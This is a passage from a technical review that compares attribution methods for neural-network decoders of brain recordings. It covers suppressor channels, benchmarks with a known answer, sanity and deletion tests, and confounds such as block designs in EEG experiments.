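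If c is 0, x₂ is irrelevant and has no weight. For any other c it is a suppressor, and most methods give it a nonzero score.

| Method | Score of the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | w₂ |
| LIME | approximately proportional to w₂ |
| Integrated gradients with baseline x′ | w₂(x₂ − x′₂) |
| SHAP, filling in missing inputs independently | w₂x₂ |
| SHAP, predicting missing inputs from the others | nonzero, and also depends on x₁ |
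| Rise in squared error after shuffling x₂ | 2w₁²c²σ₁² |
| Rise in squared error after removing x₂ | w₁²c²σ₁² |
| Activation pattern | 0 |
| FIRM, the spread of the average output across values of x₂ | 0 |
| PatternAttribution, LRP with activation patterns built in | 0 |

The methods at the bottom of the table account for how x₁ usually changes with x₂. In the heartbeat example, x₁ is on average 2 higher in trials where x₂ is 2 higher, so the average output is the same. The methods at the top effectively change x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, which shifts the output by 2. The resulting combination of values may never occur in a real recording.

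### Benchmarks with a known answer

These formulas show that a suppressor can get a high score, but not how badly it distorts a map with many inputs. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) measured this distortion on simulated images of 8 × 8 pixels in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. As in the earlier simulation of activation patterns, they placed the signal in the two left corners and the distractor in the two upper ones. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were nearly perfect at the highest strength. Their main measure was again the AUROC, here the probability that a random pixel with signal scores higher in the map than a random pixel without it.

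Activation patterns, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to a perfect score at the highest signal strength. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. LIME and two methods that shuffle the inputs levelled off at around 0.6, not far above chance. LRP and the shuffling methods gave less importance to the lower left corner, which contained only signal, than to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor.

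The ranking depends partly on the benchmark's definition of an important pixel as one related to the class, which is exactly what activation patterns measure. The top-ranked methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, also produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, and the map barely resembled the image. Someone using them to explain one trial might mostly see the average of the training data.

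Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved on to nonlinear problems. A network had to classify images of 64 × 64 pixels by the T- and L-shaped figures in them. There were four tasks:

- In the linear task, each image contains one of the two figures, always in the same place.
- In the multiplicative task, the figure scales the background instead of being added to it.
- In the third task, the figures move and rotate.
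- In the XOR task, both figures appear in every image, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign.

Each task had three backgrounds (independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs), for a total of 12 datasets of 40,000 images. Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on up to three types of network and added baselines that don't use the network, such as edge-detection filters.

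No method was best in every test. Most did worse on smoothed noise, where background pixels correlate with the pixels under a figure and so can act as suppressors. With this background, a simple edge filter outperformed nearly all methods on the moving figures and the XOR task. On moving figures in smoothed noise, the attribution maps were considerably better for a convolutional network than for a fully connected one, although the two networks were almost equally accurate (100% and 99.5%).

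The comparison of backgrounds is somewhat confounded because Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the figures until the networks could solve each task. For the multiplicative task, the strength was 0.64 in independent noise and 0.04 in smoothed noise. Only the XOR task used the same value for both. The edge filter's success is also little evidence about EEG, since it depends on figures with fairly sharp outlines on a blurred background.

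### The argument for statistical association

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, build a general argument on such findings:

1. People use attribution maps to discover relations in data, to check models and datasets for faults, and to find out what to change in the world to get a different outcome.
2. For each of these purposes, the inputs that a map marks as important have to be statistically associated with the target. A scientist who reports a discovery is claiming that a relation exists, and anyone looking for confounds must first be able to recognise associated inputs.
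3. A suitable method must therefore have what they call the statistical association property: if it marks xⱼ as important, then xⱼ and the target y are not independent.
4. Many popular methods mark suppressors, which are independent of the target.
5. These methods therefore lack the property, and their scores alone do not justify the conclusion that an input is related to the target.

Step 4 holds because a single counterexample refutes a guarantee, and the linear problems provide many. Wilming and colleagues admit that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort maps in practice, and that the frequency probably differs between fields. EEG is likely to be among the worst affected, since its channels share so much noise.

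A method can satisfy this property even if it highlights the eyes because they follow a marker, or highlights nothing at all. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but not sufficient.

For EEG, the property may even be too weak. Each source reaches many electrodes, so a channel that mainly cancels noise will usually also contain a trace of the signal. Suppose x₂ is 0.05s + d instead of d. The decoder (x₁ − x₂)/0.95 still recovers s exactly, and at s = 1 and d = 2 gradient times input gives about (3.16, −2.16). The second channel is now associated with the target, so the property no longer rules out its large score, although the map is just as misleading as before. A useful criterion for EEG would have to depend on how strong the association is. In their analytic paper, Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what score would be correct in such a case.

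Step 2 is the most disputable. It is convincing for scientific discovery but less so for checking a model, where someone may only want to know which inputs the model depends on.

### The reply that the score is correct

One defense of attribution maps is that f(x) = x₁ − x₂ does depend on x₂. If the second electrode comes loose and records only zeros, the output becomes s + d instead of s. If s is +1 or −1 and d is normally distributed with variance 4, the decoder's accuracy then falls from 100% to 69%. A map that assigned zero to x₂ would not show this risk.

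A better algorithm cannot resolve the conflict. Sundararajan and colleagues require an input to get a nonzero score if it is the only difference between a recording and its baseline and the two produce different outputs. The recording (3, 2) and the baseline (3, 0) differ only in x₂, and their outputs are 1 and 3, so x₂ needs a nonzero score. But the statistical association property requires that the same method not mark x₂ as important.

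Wilming and colleagues respond that x₁ and x₂ are correlated and so cannot vary independently in real data. Changing one alone therefore gives limited insight into how the model behaves in normal use. Haufe and colleagues add that the output of such a decoder is statistically independent of x₂, and they question whether the decoder can then be said to base its decision on x₂.

But the output is independent of the heartbeat only because the decoder uses x₂ to remove it. Both sides describe the decoder correctly but disagree about what "important" should mean, and which meaning is useful depends on the purpose.

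| Purpose | What one needs to know |
|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of a loose electrode | whether the output depends on the channel |
| Leaving out electrodes that the decoder does not need | whether the output depends on the channel |
| Finding channels that carry information about the target | whether the channel is associated with the target |
| Finding out whether a decoder exploits a confound | both, and where the association comes from |
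| Deciding where to operate or stimulate | what causes what, which neither criterion shows |

Haufe and colleagues give an example that needs both kinds of information. A hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute, such as sex. It may be using the attribute to predict performance at work, or subtracting the attribute's influence from other inputs, which makes its output less dependent on it. A nonzero score for the attribute is compatible with either, so a regulator who relied on the score alone could condemn a model for removing a bias.

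Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only inputs that the model uses and that are associated with the target. In the made-up experiment with the eyes, the heartbeat and the motor cortex, only the eye channel meets both conditions. That result is what someone looking for a confound needs, but it would not help a neuroscientist locate the imagined movement.

### Inputs that are informative only together

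Testing inputs one at a time can also miss information about the target. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the target is their product, y = x₁x₂. Given either input alone, y is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, but the two inputs together determine it. Martin and Haufe use this product to argue that testing each input's association with the target separately is not enough, but they give the inputs the values 0 and 1. With those values the example fails, because x₁ = 0 already implies y = 0.

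Something similar can happen in EEG. Imagine two brain areas that oscillate in step in one condition (y = 1) and in opposite phase in the other (y = −1), while the phase φ at the start of each trial is random:

x₁(t) = cos(ωt + φ),  x₂(t) = y · cos(ωt + φ).

Each channel alone looks the same in both conditions. Their product, averaged over time, is ½ in one condition and −½ in the other, so a network that multiplies them can decode the condition perfectly. The statistical association property implies that a map should mark neither channel.

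The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has the same structure. In both classes, each pixel of the two figures is positive as often as it is negative, so no pixel on its own is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues say that their correct answer matches the definition based on association, but it comes from how they constructed the images.

A less extreme case is a rhythm that weakens in one condition. If its phase is random, the voltage at any given moment averages zero in both conditions but varies less when the rhythm is weaker. The voltage is therefore associated with the label, even though their covariance is zero. An activation pattern computed from raw voltages and labels would miss this association, but one computed from band power would show it.

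If the property were applied to groups of channels instead, the pair x₁ and x₂ in the product example would pass, because it is clearly associated with the target. The pair in the heartbeat example would also pass, so the test would no longer show that one of its channels contains only noise.

Martin and Haufe therefore bring in causal knowledge. An ordinary Shapley value compares predictions with and without an input Xⱼ, given the observed values of a group S of other inputs. Their version, cc-Shapley, calculates what would happen if someone set those other inputs to their values:

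E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

If someone intervened to fix a patient's glucose at 130, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast would provide no information about the disease. Carbohydrates therefore get a score of zero.

The cc-Shapley method requires a causal graph, which the data alone generally cannot provide. Take three variables with values of +1 or −1 that satisfy x₂ = y · x₁. The method gives the entire score to x₂ if x₁ and y cause x₂, but to x₁ if x₂ and y cause x₁, even though both graphs produce exactly the same data. It also assumes that no hidden variable influences several inputs at once, but in EEG every source does.

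### PatternLocal

For a nonlinear network, a single activation pattern cannot show that different channels matter in different trials. PatternLocal, which Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced, computes a separate pattern around each input. It works in five steps:

1. Choose the input x* to explain and, if it has many values, simplify it, for example by grouping neighbouring pixels.
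2. Fit a linear model with weights w that approximates the network near x*. LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient can supply these weights.
3. Apply the linear model to the training data, which gives an output ỹ = wᵀx for each example.
4. Weight the training examples by their similarity to x*.
5. Regress each input value on ỹ, using these weights.

With a penalty λ that keeps the estimates stable, the result is

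a = Cov*(x, ỹ) / (Var*(ỹ) + λ),

where the star means that examples near x* count more. Apart from the penalty and the weighting, this is the formula for the activation pattern of a single extracted signal. Gjølbye and colleagues use the output of the linear model rather than the true label because they want to explain the network and not just the task.

They illustrate the method with three channels, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and a target that depends on the sign of s₁s₂. A network can compute this product as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets as much weight as x₁. The linear model's output is

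x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = s₁ + 2s₂,

from which d has vanished. Its covariance with x₃ is zero, and the pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0).

#### The choice of neighbourhood

The calculation for the toy example uses the covariances of the whole dataset, as if concentrating on similar examples did not change them. But it does. The heartbeat example shows by how much, if s and d are normally distributed with variances 1 and 4 and the weights of the training examples fall off with distance like a normal curve with standard deviation b. Without a penalty, the pattern is then proportional to

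(1, −1 / (1 + b²/4)).

For b = 10, about five times the standard deviation of the channels, the suppressor's score is only −0.04. It is −0.31 for b = 3 and −0.8 for b = 1. As b shrinks toward zero, the pattern approaches the original weights (1, −1). This happens because the shared disturbance hardly varies among nearly identical examples, so their covariances contain little information about it.

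A wide neighbourhood therefore removes suppressors better, while a narrow one gives a better linear approximation of a nonlinear network. Gjølbye and colleagues used an optimiser to set the width and shape of the neighbourhood and the penalty. It ran 200 trials for each dataset and network and selected the settings whose maps came closest to the true answer on validation images. They tuned the other methods the same way, but LIME had only one setting to adjust and several methods had none. Real recordings have no true answer to compare against, so a researcher would have to choose the neighbourhood by some other criterion, and the published results do not show how well that would work.

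#### Results

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed all other methods on the XOR task. It also clearly outperformed them on moving figures in independent noise, but the edge filters matched or beat it when the noise was smoothed. Separately, Gjølbye and colleagues kept the signal strength fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. PatternLocal remained stable, while all other methods got worse. This is better evidence that PatternLocal handles suppressors than a comparison in which the signal strength also changes.

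Another test used slices from anatomical MRI scans with artificial lesions, and the network had to classify the lesions' shape. The results depend on how much of the importance map is counted. One measure is how far the importance would have to move to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image, so lower is better. Over the whole map, PatternLocal scored 0.166 and integrated gradients 0.101. With only regions above 0.9 importance kept, PatternLocal had the best score, 0.102, against 0.166 for integrated gradients. Even then, 83% of PatternLocal's remaining importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, although that figure varied enormously between images.

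Gjølbye and colleagues did not test PatternLocal on EEG, MEG or fMRI recordings. To work on EEG, the method would need training examples that resemble the one being explained and in which each input means roughly the same thing. Images of brain anatomy in a standard position meet this condition, but raw EEG voltages do not if the phase of a rhythm changes from trial to trial. Using the power in each channel and frequency band as the simplified input would make trials easier to compare but discard the phase relations between channels.

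## Whether an attribution map reflects the trained network

No real recording comes with a correct attribution map, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. They mostly use four kinds of test, which measure different properties, so a method can pass one and fail another.

| Test | What passing shows | What failing can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate a signal and look for it in the map | The map marks where this kind of signal is | The method missed the signal, or the network did not use it |
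| Randomise the network's weights or its training labels and see whether the map changes | The map is not just a picture of the recording | The map mostly reflects the recording or the network's architecture |
| Remove the inputs with the highest scores and watch the output | The output depends on these inputs | The scores are wrong, or other inputs can replace the removed ones |
| Compare the map with known physiology | The map looks as expected | The map is wrong, the network uses something else, or the expectation is wrong |

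### Finding a simulated signal

In simulated EEG, the researcher decides where and when the signal occurs and at what frequency. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG using simulated ground truth*, compared twelve attribution methods on such data. In a literature search in November 2021, they had found only 33 EEG studies that explained a deep network, most often with saliency, the plain gradient.

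Their simulation places a source in a detailed model of the head, gives it a signal and computes the voltages at 62 electrodes over one second. Random sources elsewhere in the brain add noise. A convolutional network then has to solve one of three tasks:

- In the temporal task, there are four classes of trials, each with a brief voltage peak that differs in timing, sign or source.
- In the spectral task, there are four classes with bursts in different frequency bands, from 3–8 Hz up to 30–58 Hz.
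- In the spatial task, the source is in either the left or the right hemisphere.

They ran each task at five noise levels. With the least noise, the networks classified at least 98% of trials correctly in every task. With the most noise, accuracy fell to 74% in the temporal task and 42% in the spectral task, where guessing gives 25%, and to 72% in the spatial task, where guessing gives 50%.

For the temporal and spectral tasks, they measured what share of a map's total score fell on the part of the recording that contained the signal. DeepLIFT did best, closely followed by LRP and gradient times input. Grad-CAM did poorly because it scores a late layer with coarse resolution in time. For the spatial task, they compared the maps with the signal's true distribution over the scalp. Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM, a variant that masks parts of the input, were among the most accurate methods, although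 Grad-CAM's maps deteriorated quickly in the noisiest data. DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input also did well, but the results for LRP and gradient times input are barely independent because the two methods give nearly the same scores in ReLU networks like this one.

In the spectral task, the correct map marks when the burst occurs but not its frequency, so a method can get a perfect score without showing which band the network uses. The bursts also last 400 to 600 milliseconds, about half the trial, so a map with the same value everywhere would already score about 0.5. Most of the twelve methods did well on this task.

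In all three tasks, the correct map shows where the signal is, which may differ from what the network uses. In the spatial task, a network could use only the electrodes on the left side of the head and output "right" whenever they carry no signal. A faithful map of this network would leave the right side blank and score poorly in every trial with a source on the right. A faithful map would also score lower for highlighting electrodes that the network uses only to cancel noise. The simulation therefore measures how well a method finds the signal, and it measures faithfulness only if the network uses the whole signal and little else.

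### Randomising the weights or the labels

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more direct check for image networks. They computed the map for a trained network, replaced the weights with random numbers and computed it again. In another version, they trained a second network on data with shuffled labels and compared its maps with the original ones. If the maps barely change, they cannot show what the original network learned.

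Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal applied both versions to their simulated EEG. They compared the maps by their correlation and by a measure of how similar two images look to people. The table shows the results for some of the methods. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that passes only positive values back through the network.

| Method | Finds when the signal occurs | Finds where it occurs | Changes after randomisation |
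|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, LRP, gradient × input | very well | well | yes |
| Grad-CAM | poorly | very well | yes |
| ScoreCAM | poorly | very well | too little |
| Saliency | well | well | too little |
| Guided backpropagation | well | poorly | too little |

Saliency maps located the signal fairly well, but they looked much the same when the network had random weights or had been trained on shuffled labels. A strong signal in the recording affects which units are active even in an untrained network, so it can appear in the map without any learning. A neuroscientist might correctly conclude from such a map that something happened at that moment in the recording, but not that the network had learned to use it.

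Passing this check is only a minimum requirement. A method that returned new random numbers every time would pass it perfectly.

The check also gives different results in different studies. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, tested nine methods on fMRI and obtained almost the opposite ranking. They used three datasets. In one, people moved a hand, a foot or the tongue; in another, they looked at faces, bodies, places or tools; in the third, they felt heat on the forearm or thought about a break-up. For the label test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised them, with 85% to 99% accuracy on the training examples but chance accuracy on new ones. The maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation were among those that changed most, while the maps from LRP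 and gradient times input changed less.

Part of the explanation may be how the studies measured similarity. Suppose that four inputs have the values (10, 10, 1, 1). A trained linear decoder has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and a random one has (1, 1, −1, −1). Gradient times input then gives the maps

(10, −10, 1, −1) and (10, 10, −1, −1).

The correlation between the two maps is exactly 0, so the method passes. But if we ignore the signs, both maps are (10, 10, 1, 1) and the method fails completely. The maps have large and small values in the same places because both are multiplied by the recording. Thomas and colleagues used mutual information, which detects any statistical dependence between two maps, including this one, which a correlation between signed maps can miss.

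This doesn't explain why saliency did so badly on EEG. The two studies also differ in their networks and data. Thomas and colleagues ranked the methods relative to DeepLIFT, while Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal set a fixed limit on how similar the maps could be. Researchers who want to rely on this check should therefore run it on their own network and recordings, which takes little effort, at least for random weights.

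### Removing the inputs with the highest scores

If a map correctly shows what the network relies on, removing the inputs with the highest scores should change the output more than removing other inputs. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models for EEG-based brain computer interfaces*, tested this on real EEG with two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and InterpretableCNN. The three datasets covered imagined movements, responses to feedback about errors, and drowsiness in a driving simulator.

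The deletion test measured how the probability of the network's original prediction changed as the values with the highest scores were set to zero, one percent of the recording at a time. The sensitivity test measured the correlation between the summed scores of a short stretch of one channel and the change in the output when that stretch was set to zero, using 100 random places. Maps of random numbers served as a baseline.

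The seven methods fell into two groups. For gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, the median correlation in the sensitivity test was between 0.4 and 1, depending on the dataset and network, and deleting less than a tenth of the recording lowered the probability to below 0.2. For saliency, guided backpropagation and a related method called deconvolution, the median correlations were mostly around 0, and the maps were mostly no better than random ones.

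Cui and colleagues explain the difference with a linear decoder. Setting the input xᵢ to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ. Gradient times input gives exactly this score, as do the other successful methods when their baseline is zero. Saliency gives |wᵢ|, which is the same for every recording, so it can assign a high score to an input that is already zero, where deletion changes nothing. It also ignores the sign of the contribution, so its highest scores include evidence against the prediction, and deleting that evidence makes the network more confident.

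The tests therefore favour methods that calculate nearly the same thing as the tests do. For a linear decoder, gradient times input always passes them. The results are still useful because the networks were not linear, and the successful methods still tracked their output. But the results don't show that saliency misrepresents the effect of small changes, which neither test measured.

Passing such a test also does not show that an input contains the signal of interest. In the heartbeat example, the scores (3, −2) correctly predict how setting either channel to zero changes the output, even though the second channel contains only the heartbeat.

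Deletion with zeros has the same weakness as occlusion. Širca and colleagues found that BrainOmni was sensitive to zeros in random channels, and the same sensitivity appeared with whole regions of electrodes that should matter for a task. Setting these regions to zero lowered accuracy by 12.0 percentage points on average, while leaving them out lowered it by only 3.8. A deletion test with zeros would therefore exaggerate how much information BrainOmni gets from these electrodes.

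#### Good methods can give bad maps of single trials

Even the successful methods were unreliable for some trials. When the deleted stretches were half as long as the recording, the correlations for drowsiness stayed between 0.8 and 1, but those for imagined movements ranged from 0.6 to 1 with EEGNet and from 0.2 to 0.8 with InterpretableCNN.

Cui and colleagues examined a trial that InterpretableCNN misclassified. The map marked electrode CP3, near the top of the head, as the main reason for the error, but deleting this channel raised the probability of the wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.98. They could not say why the map failed. With a similar-looking map for EEGNet, deleting the highlighted short stretches, 7% of the recording, reduced the probability from 0.5 to 0, but deleting the whole of the top channel reduced it only to 0.45. They recommend publishing the results of such deletion tests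 next to each map, which seems sensible for anyone who wants to explain a single decision, for instance to a clinician.

Thomas and colleagues also ran a deletion test on their fMRI networks. They set the voxels with the highest scores to zero until accuracy dropped to chance. This took fewer voxels with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, LRP and gradient times input than with the plain gradient or guided backpropagation. The EEG and fMRI results are therefore consistent for deletion, but not for randomisation.

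### Simulated tests of foundation models

Most of this evidence comes from small convolutional networks. Širca and colleagues cite Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal as evidence that LRP and gradient times input pass sanity checks on EEG, but apply these methods to foundation models with attention layers. LRP needs different rules for those layers, so the earlier results support this use only indirectly.

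In *EEG-PRISM*, Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026) tested attribution on five networks with simulated signals. They call all five foundation models, but only LaBraM, CBraMod and LUNA are pretrained. EEGNet and AttentionBaseNet are specialised networks that they trained from scratch.

EEG-PRISM converts a map of channels and time points into a map of frequencies or brain sources. It writes the recording as x = Wz, where z contains the strengths of the frequencies or sources and W turns them back into voltages. If input xⱼ has the score Aⱼ, then component i gets the score

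Bᵢ = zᵢ · Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ Aⱼ / xⱼ.

With gradient times input, Aⱼ/xⱼ is the gradient, so by the chain rule Bᵢ is the component's strength times the output's sensitivity to it. For frequency bands, this is equivalent to splitting the recording into bands before scoring it. For sources, W is the forward model, and zᵢ has to come from solving the inverse problem, which requires extra assumptions.

In the simulation, a source at a random place in the brain oscillates in one of four frequency bands, and the network has to identify the band. The band with the highest attribution score was correct in 94% to 100% of trials, depending on the network and attribution method. To test location, Shama and colleagues divided the brain into five regions. The centre of the highest-scoring sources was in the correct region in 60% to 69% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing. On average, it was about 3 centimetres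 from the true source.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the task is so easy that all five networks classified at least 99.5% of trials correctly. The classes differ only in their frequency band, so a network that solves the task must be using the band. But people use attribution maps when a recording contains several signals and they don't know which the network uses.

The factor zᵢ makes the test even easier. If a simulated recording contains almost nothing outside the alpha band, zᵢ is close to zero for all other frequencies, and so are their scores, whatever the network has learned. Locations have the same problem. The class does not depend on where the source is, so the network does not need to represent its position. Shama and colleagues consider it a strength that their method still finds the source, but zᵢ is large near the true source even if the network has random weights.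 The map may therefore only show where the signal was strong, which an estimate of the sources would show without any network. Comparing the maps with those of an untrained network would settle this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

A harder simulation would contain two equally strong rhythms, only one of which predicts the class. A map that reflected the network would have to highlight only the predictive rhythm. Real recordings can also provide a signal of known origin, such as the heartbeat, which Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used to check maps of LaBraM.

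### Agreement with known physiology

Many studies of real recordings support their maps by noting that the highlighted regions are plausible, such as the motor cortex for movements. Thomas and colleagues examined whether the methods that best reflect the trained network also produce the most plausible maps. They judged plausibility against a conventional group analysis of the same fMRI data, which tests each voxel separately for a relation to the mental state.

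They found that the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and their variants did worse in the deletion test, but their maps were more similar to the group analysis than those of DeepLIFT, integrated gradients or LRP. The published version of the study, *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023), added a second standard, brain maps that the tool NeuroQuery predicts from the results of 13,459 publications. The methods ranked in a similar order against these maps.

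In their maps for people looking at faces, for example, most methods highlighted the fusiform face area, a region known to respond to faces. The group analysis also found activity in several other regions, including the precuneus and parts of the temporal lobe. The gradient maps included these regions, but the maps from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP did not.

Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Many voxels carry nearly the same information, so a network needs only some of them. A faithful map shows only the voxels the network uses, whereas the group analysis shows all the voxels related to the mental state. This convincingly explains why faithful maps differ from the group analysis, but it is less clear why gradient maps should come closer to it. If a network ignores a voxel, the gradient there is also zero, so redundancy alone cannot make the missing regions appear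 in a gradient map.

They recommend DeepLIFT and similar methods to researchers who want to understand the network, and gradient methods to those who want to know how brain activity relates to mental states. The first recommendation follows from the deletion test. The second is harder to justify, because gradient maps are chosen for their resemblance to the group analysis. Researchers who want to know how brain activity relates to mental states could use the group analysis itself, which measures this directly without a network.

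#### Why plausibility is weak evidence

Choosing a method by how plausible its maps are can favour the wrong method. For example, if seven of ten networks that decode hand movements use signals from the motor cortex and three use signals from the eyes, a method that always shows correctly what the network uses will produce the map neuroscientists expect seven times, while one that always highlights the motor cortex will do so all ten times. Judging by plausibility would favour the second method, even though it is wrong about the three networks that most need checking.

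Checking a map's plausibility doesn't help with a surprising finding either. A map that highlights an unexpected region fails the check whether the network has detected an unknown brain process or used a confound, or the attribution method has misrepresented the network. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes a comparison of LRP maps with a meta-analysis of earlier brain studies. The maps matched the meta-analysis when people looked at bodies and faces, but less well when they looked at places and tools. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the maps for places and tools were wrong, the network used other regions, or the meta-analysis was incomplete.

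The standard can also be vague enough to fit many results. Shama and colleagues applied EEG-PRISM to a LaBraM model that distinguished autistic people from a control group with 66% accuracy. The maps emphasised the delta band (the slowest rhythms) for autism and the alpha band for the controls, which the researchers describe as consistent with earlier studies. But in their introduction they call the findings on autism mixed and mention evidence of differences in fast activity such as gamma, so a map that emphasised gamma could also have counted as consistent.

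Shama and colleagues' results on epilepsy are easier to check because clinicians had noted where each patient's seizures began. They trained the networks only to detect seizures, yet the region with the highest score matched the clinical notes in about 50% of cases. Guessing among the five regions would be correct 20% of the time, but always naming the right posterior region would be correct for 36% of patients, because seizures began there in 45 of the 124. The maps seem to contain information about where seizures begin, but some of it may again come from the strength of the recorded activity rather than from anything the network learned.

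Širca and colleagues more cautiously present their maps of five foundation models and EEGNet as a test of plausibility, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for trusting a decoder. Many of the maps pass this test, with most models' scores concentrated on central electrodes for movements and on electrodes at the back of the head for responses to visual stimuli. For imagined movements, though, the maps of NeuroRVQ, LaBraM and EEGNet also have high scores at the front of the head. These could come from eye movements, so a map may contain an artefact even when its main peak is in the right place.

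BrainOmni's maps are spread over most of the scalp. This may be because the model compresses the channels into 16 abstract signals before its attention layers, or because the attribution is faulty, since one step in BrainOmni has no proper gradient. For executed movements, setting the central electrodes to zero lowered BrainOmni's accuracy by 24.7 percentage points, close to the 23.5-point drop for REVE, whose attribution scores are much more concentrated. Setting a control region to zero lowered BrainOmni's accuracy by only 6.0 points. This suggests that BrainOmni depends on the central electrodes more than its map indicates, though its sensitivity to zeros makes the comparison uncertain.

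Širca and colleagues left two datasets from the PhysioNet archive out of the attribution analysis. For imagined movements in this archive, all six models lost more accuracy without the control electrodes than without the central ones, probably because the recordings contain eye movements that reveal the correct class. Leaving the datasets out makes sense in a study of brain signals, but it also removes the cases where a correct map should look implausible. If a method had still highlighted the central electrodes there, as textbooks would predict, that would have been evidence against the method.

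## Eye movements, visual cues and other signals that vary with the task

The conditions of an experiment usually differ in more than the brain process of interest. People who imagine moving the right hand may also look to the right, or see a different arrow on the screen. These extra differences are confounds, and a shortcut is a decision rule that exploits them. Researchers also call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language.

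Testing a decoder on new trials does not reveal a shortcut if those trials contain the same confound. Suppose that in the laboratory, people's eyes turn towards the correct side in 95% of trials, while the signal from the motor cortex identifies the correct hand in 70%. A network that uses only eye movements is then right in 95% of both training and test trials. At home, where the eyes move independently of the imagined hand, its accuracy falls to 50%, while a network that uses the motor cortex still reaches 70%. Someone choosing between them by laboratory test scores would pick the network that does worse at home.

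Testing on held-out data shows whether a network has memorised chance features of its training trials. It reveals a confound only if the confound's relation to the target differs between the training and test data, which depends on how researchers split the recordings.

### Forty classes in forty blocks

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could tell from EEG which of 40 classes of object a person was looking at, with an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six people each saw 2,000 images, for half a second per image. All 50 images of a class appeared consecutively in one block, and the test trials came from the same blocks as the training trials.

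EEG drifts slowly, for example because the electrical potential of the skin changes, so signals recorded close together in time resemble each other. A network could therefore recognise the block and infer the class without using any response to the images. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, which later appeared as *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, tested this in several ways:

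- They gave the original network a single millisecond from each trial, chosen at random. It still reached 92.9%, although one moment contains almost nothing of how the brain processes an image.
- They trained on five people and tested on the sixth. Accuracy fell to chance.
- They recorded a new person twice. With the images in blocks, some classifiers were nearly perfect on the unfiltered data. With the images in random order, all of them were at chance.
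- They took the random-order recording and gave all trials in a block the same arbitrary label, whatever the images showed. Some classifiers were again nearly perfect.
- They removed the slow frequencies from the original data. The accuracy of the original network fell from 93% to about 30%.

The arbitrary labels are the most telling result, because no response to the images could have predicted them.

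In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues conceded that the original study had used unfiltered data and that drift had inflated its accuracy. After filtering, their best network still reached 48.8% using only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz, which they consider too fast to reflect slow drift. They also tested their networks on the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. A network that recognises the time of recording should assign these segments to the class shown before or after the blank screen. The networks did so in 4% to 9% of cases, compared with 5% expected by chance. They attribute Li and colleagues' results to sessions of more than 23 minutes without reported breaks, in which people stop paying attention, and to training a separate network for each person.

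The reply makes a good case that the amount of drift depends on the recording, but it doesn't establish that the remaining 50% comes from the images, because a fast rhythm can grow stronger or weaker slowly, for instance as a muscle tenses. The blank-screen test is also hard to interpret, because a network trained only on people looking at images may fail on blank screens for reasons unrelated to time. Palazzo and colleagues also made random-order recordings. With arbitrary block labels, one type of network reached 19.6% on these recordings, compared with 33.5% on the block design. With the correct labels, no network exceeded 3%. They argue that random order weakens the brain's response to the images, which may be true, but neither group could decode the 40 classes once class was no longer tied to time.

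In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG from ten watermelons, which have no brain activity, for more than an hour each. They labelled the signals as if the watermelons had taken part in three well-known experiments, and did the same with recordings of ten people who had been listening to speech. They then trained a simple network to predict the labels and tested it either on new trials from the same blocks or on new blocks.

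| Imitated experiment | Chance | Watermelons, same blocks | Watermelons, new blocks | People, same blocks | People, new blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 classes of images | 2.5% | 88.8% | not possible | 69.8% | not possible |
| Four emotions | 25% | 88.7% | 24.7% | 74.4% | 25.3% |
| Attention to the left or right | 50% | 82.7% | 50.0% | 93.3% | 59.3% |

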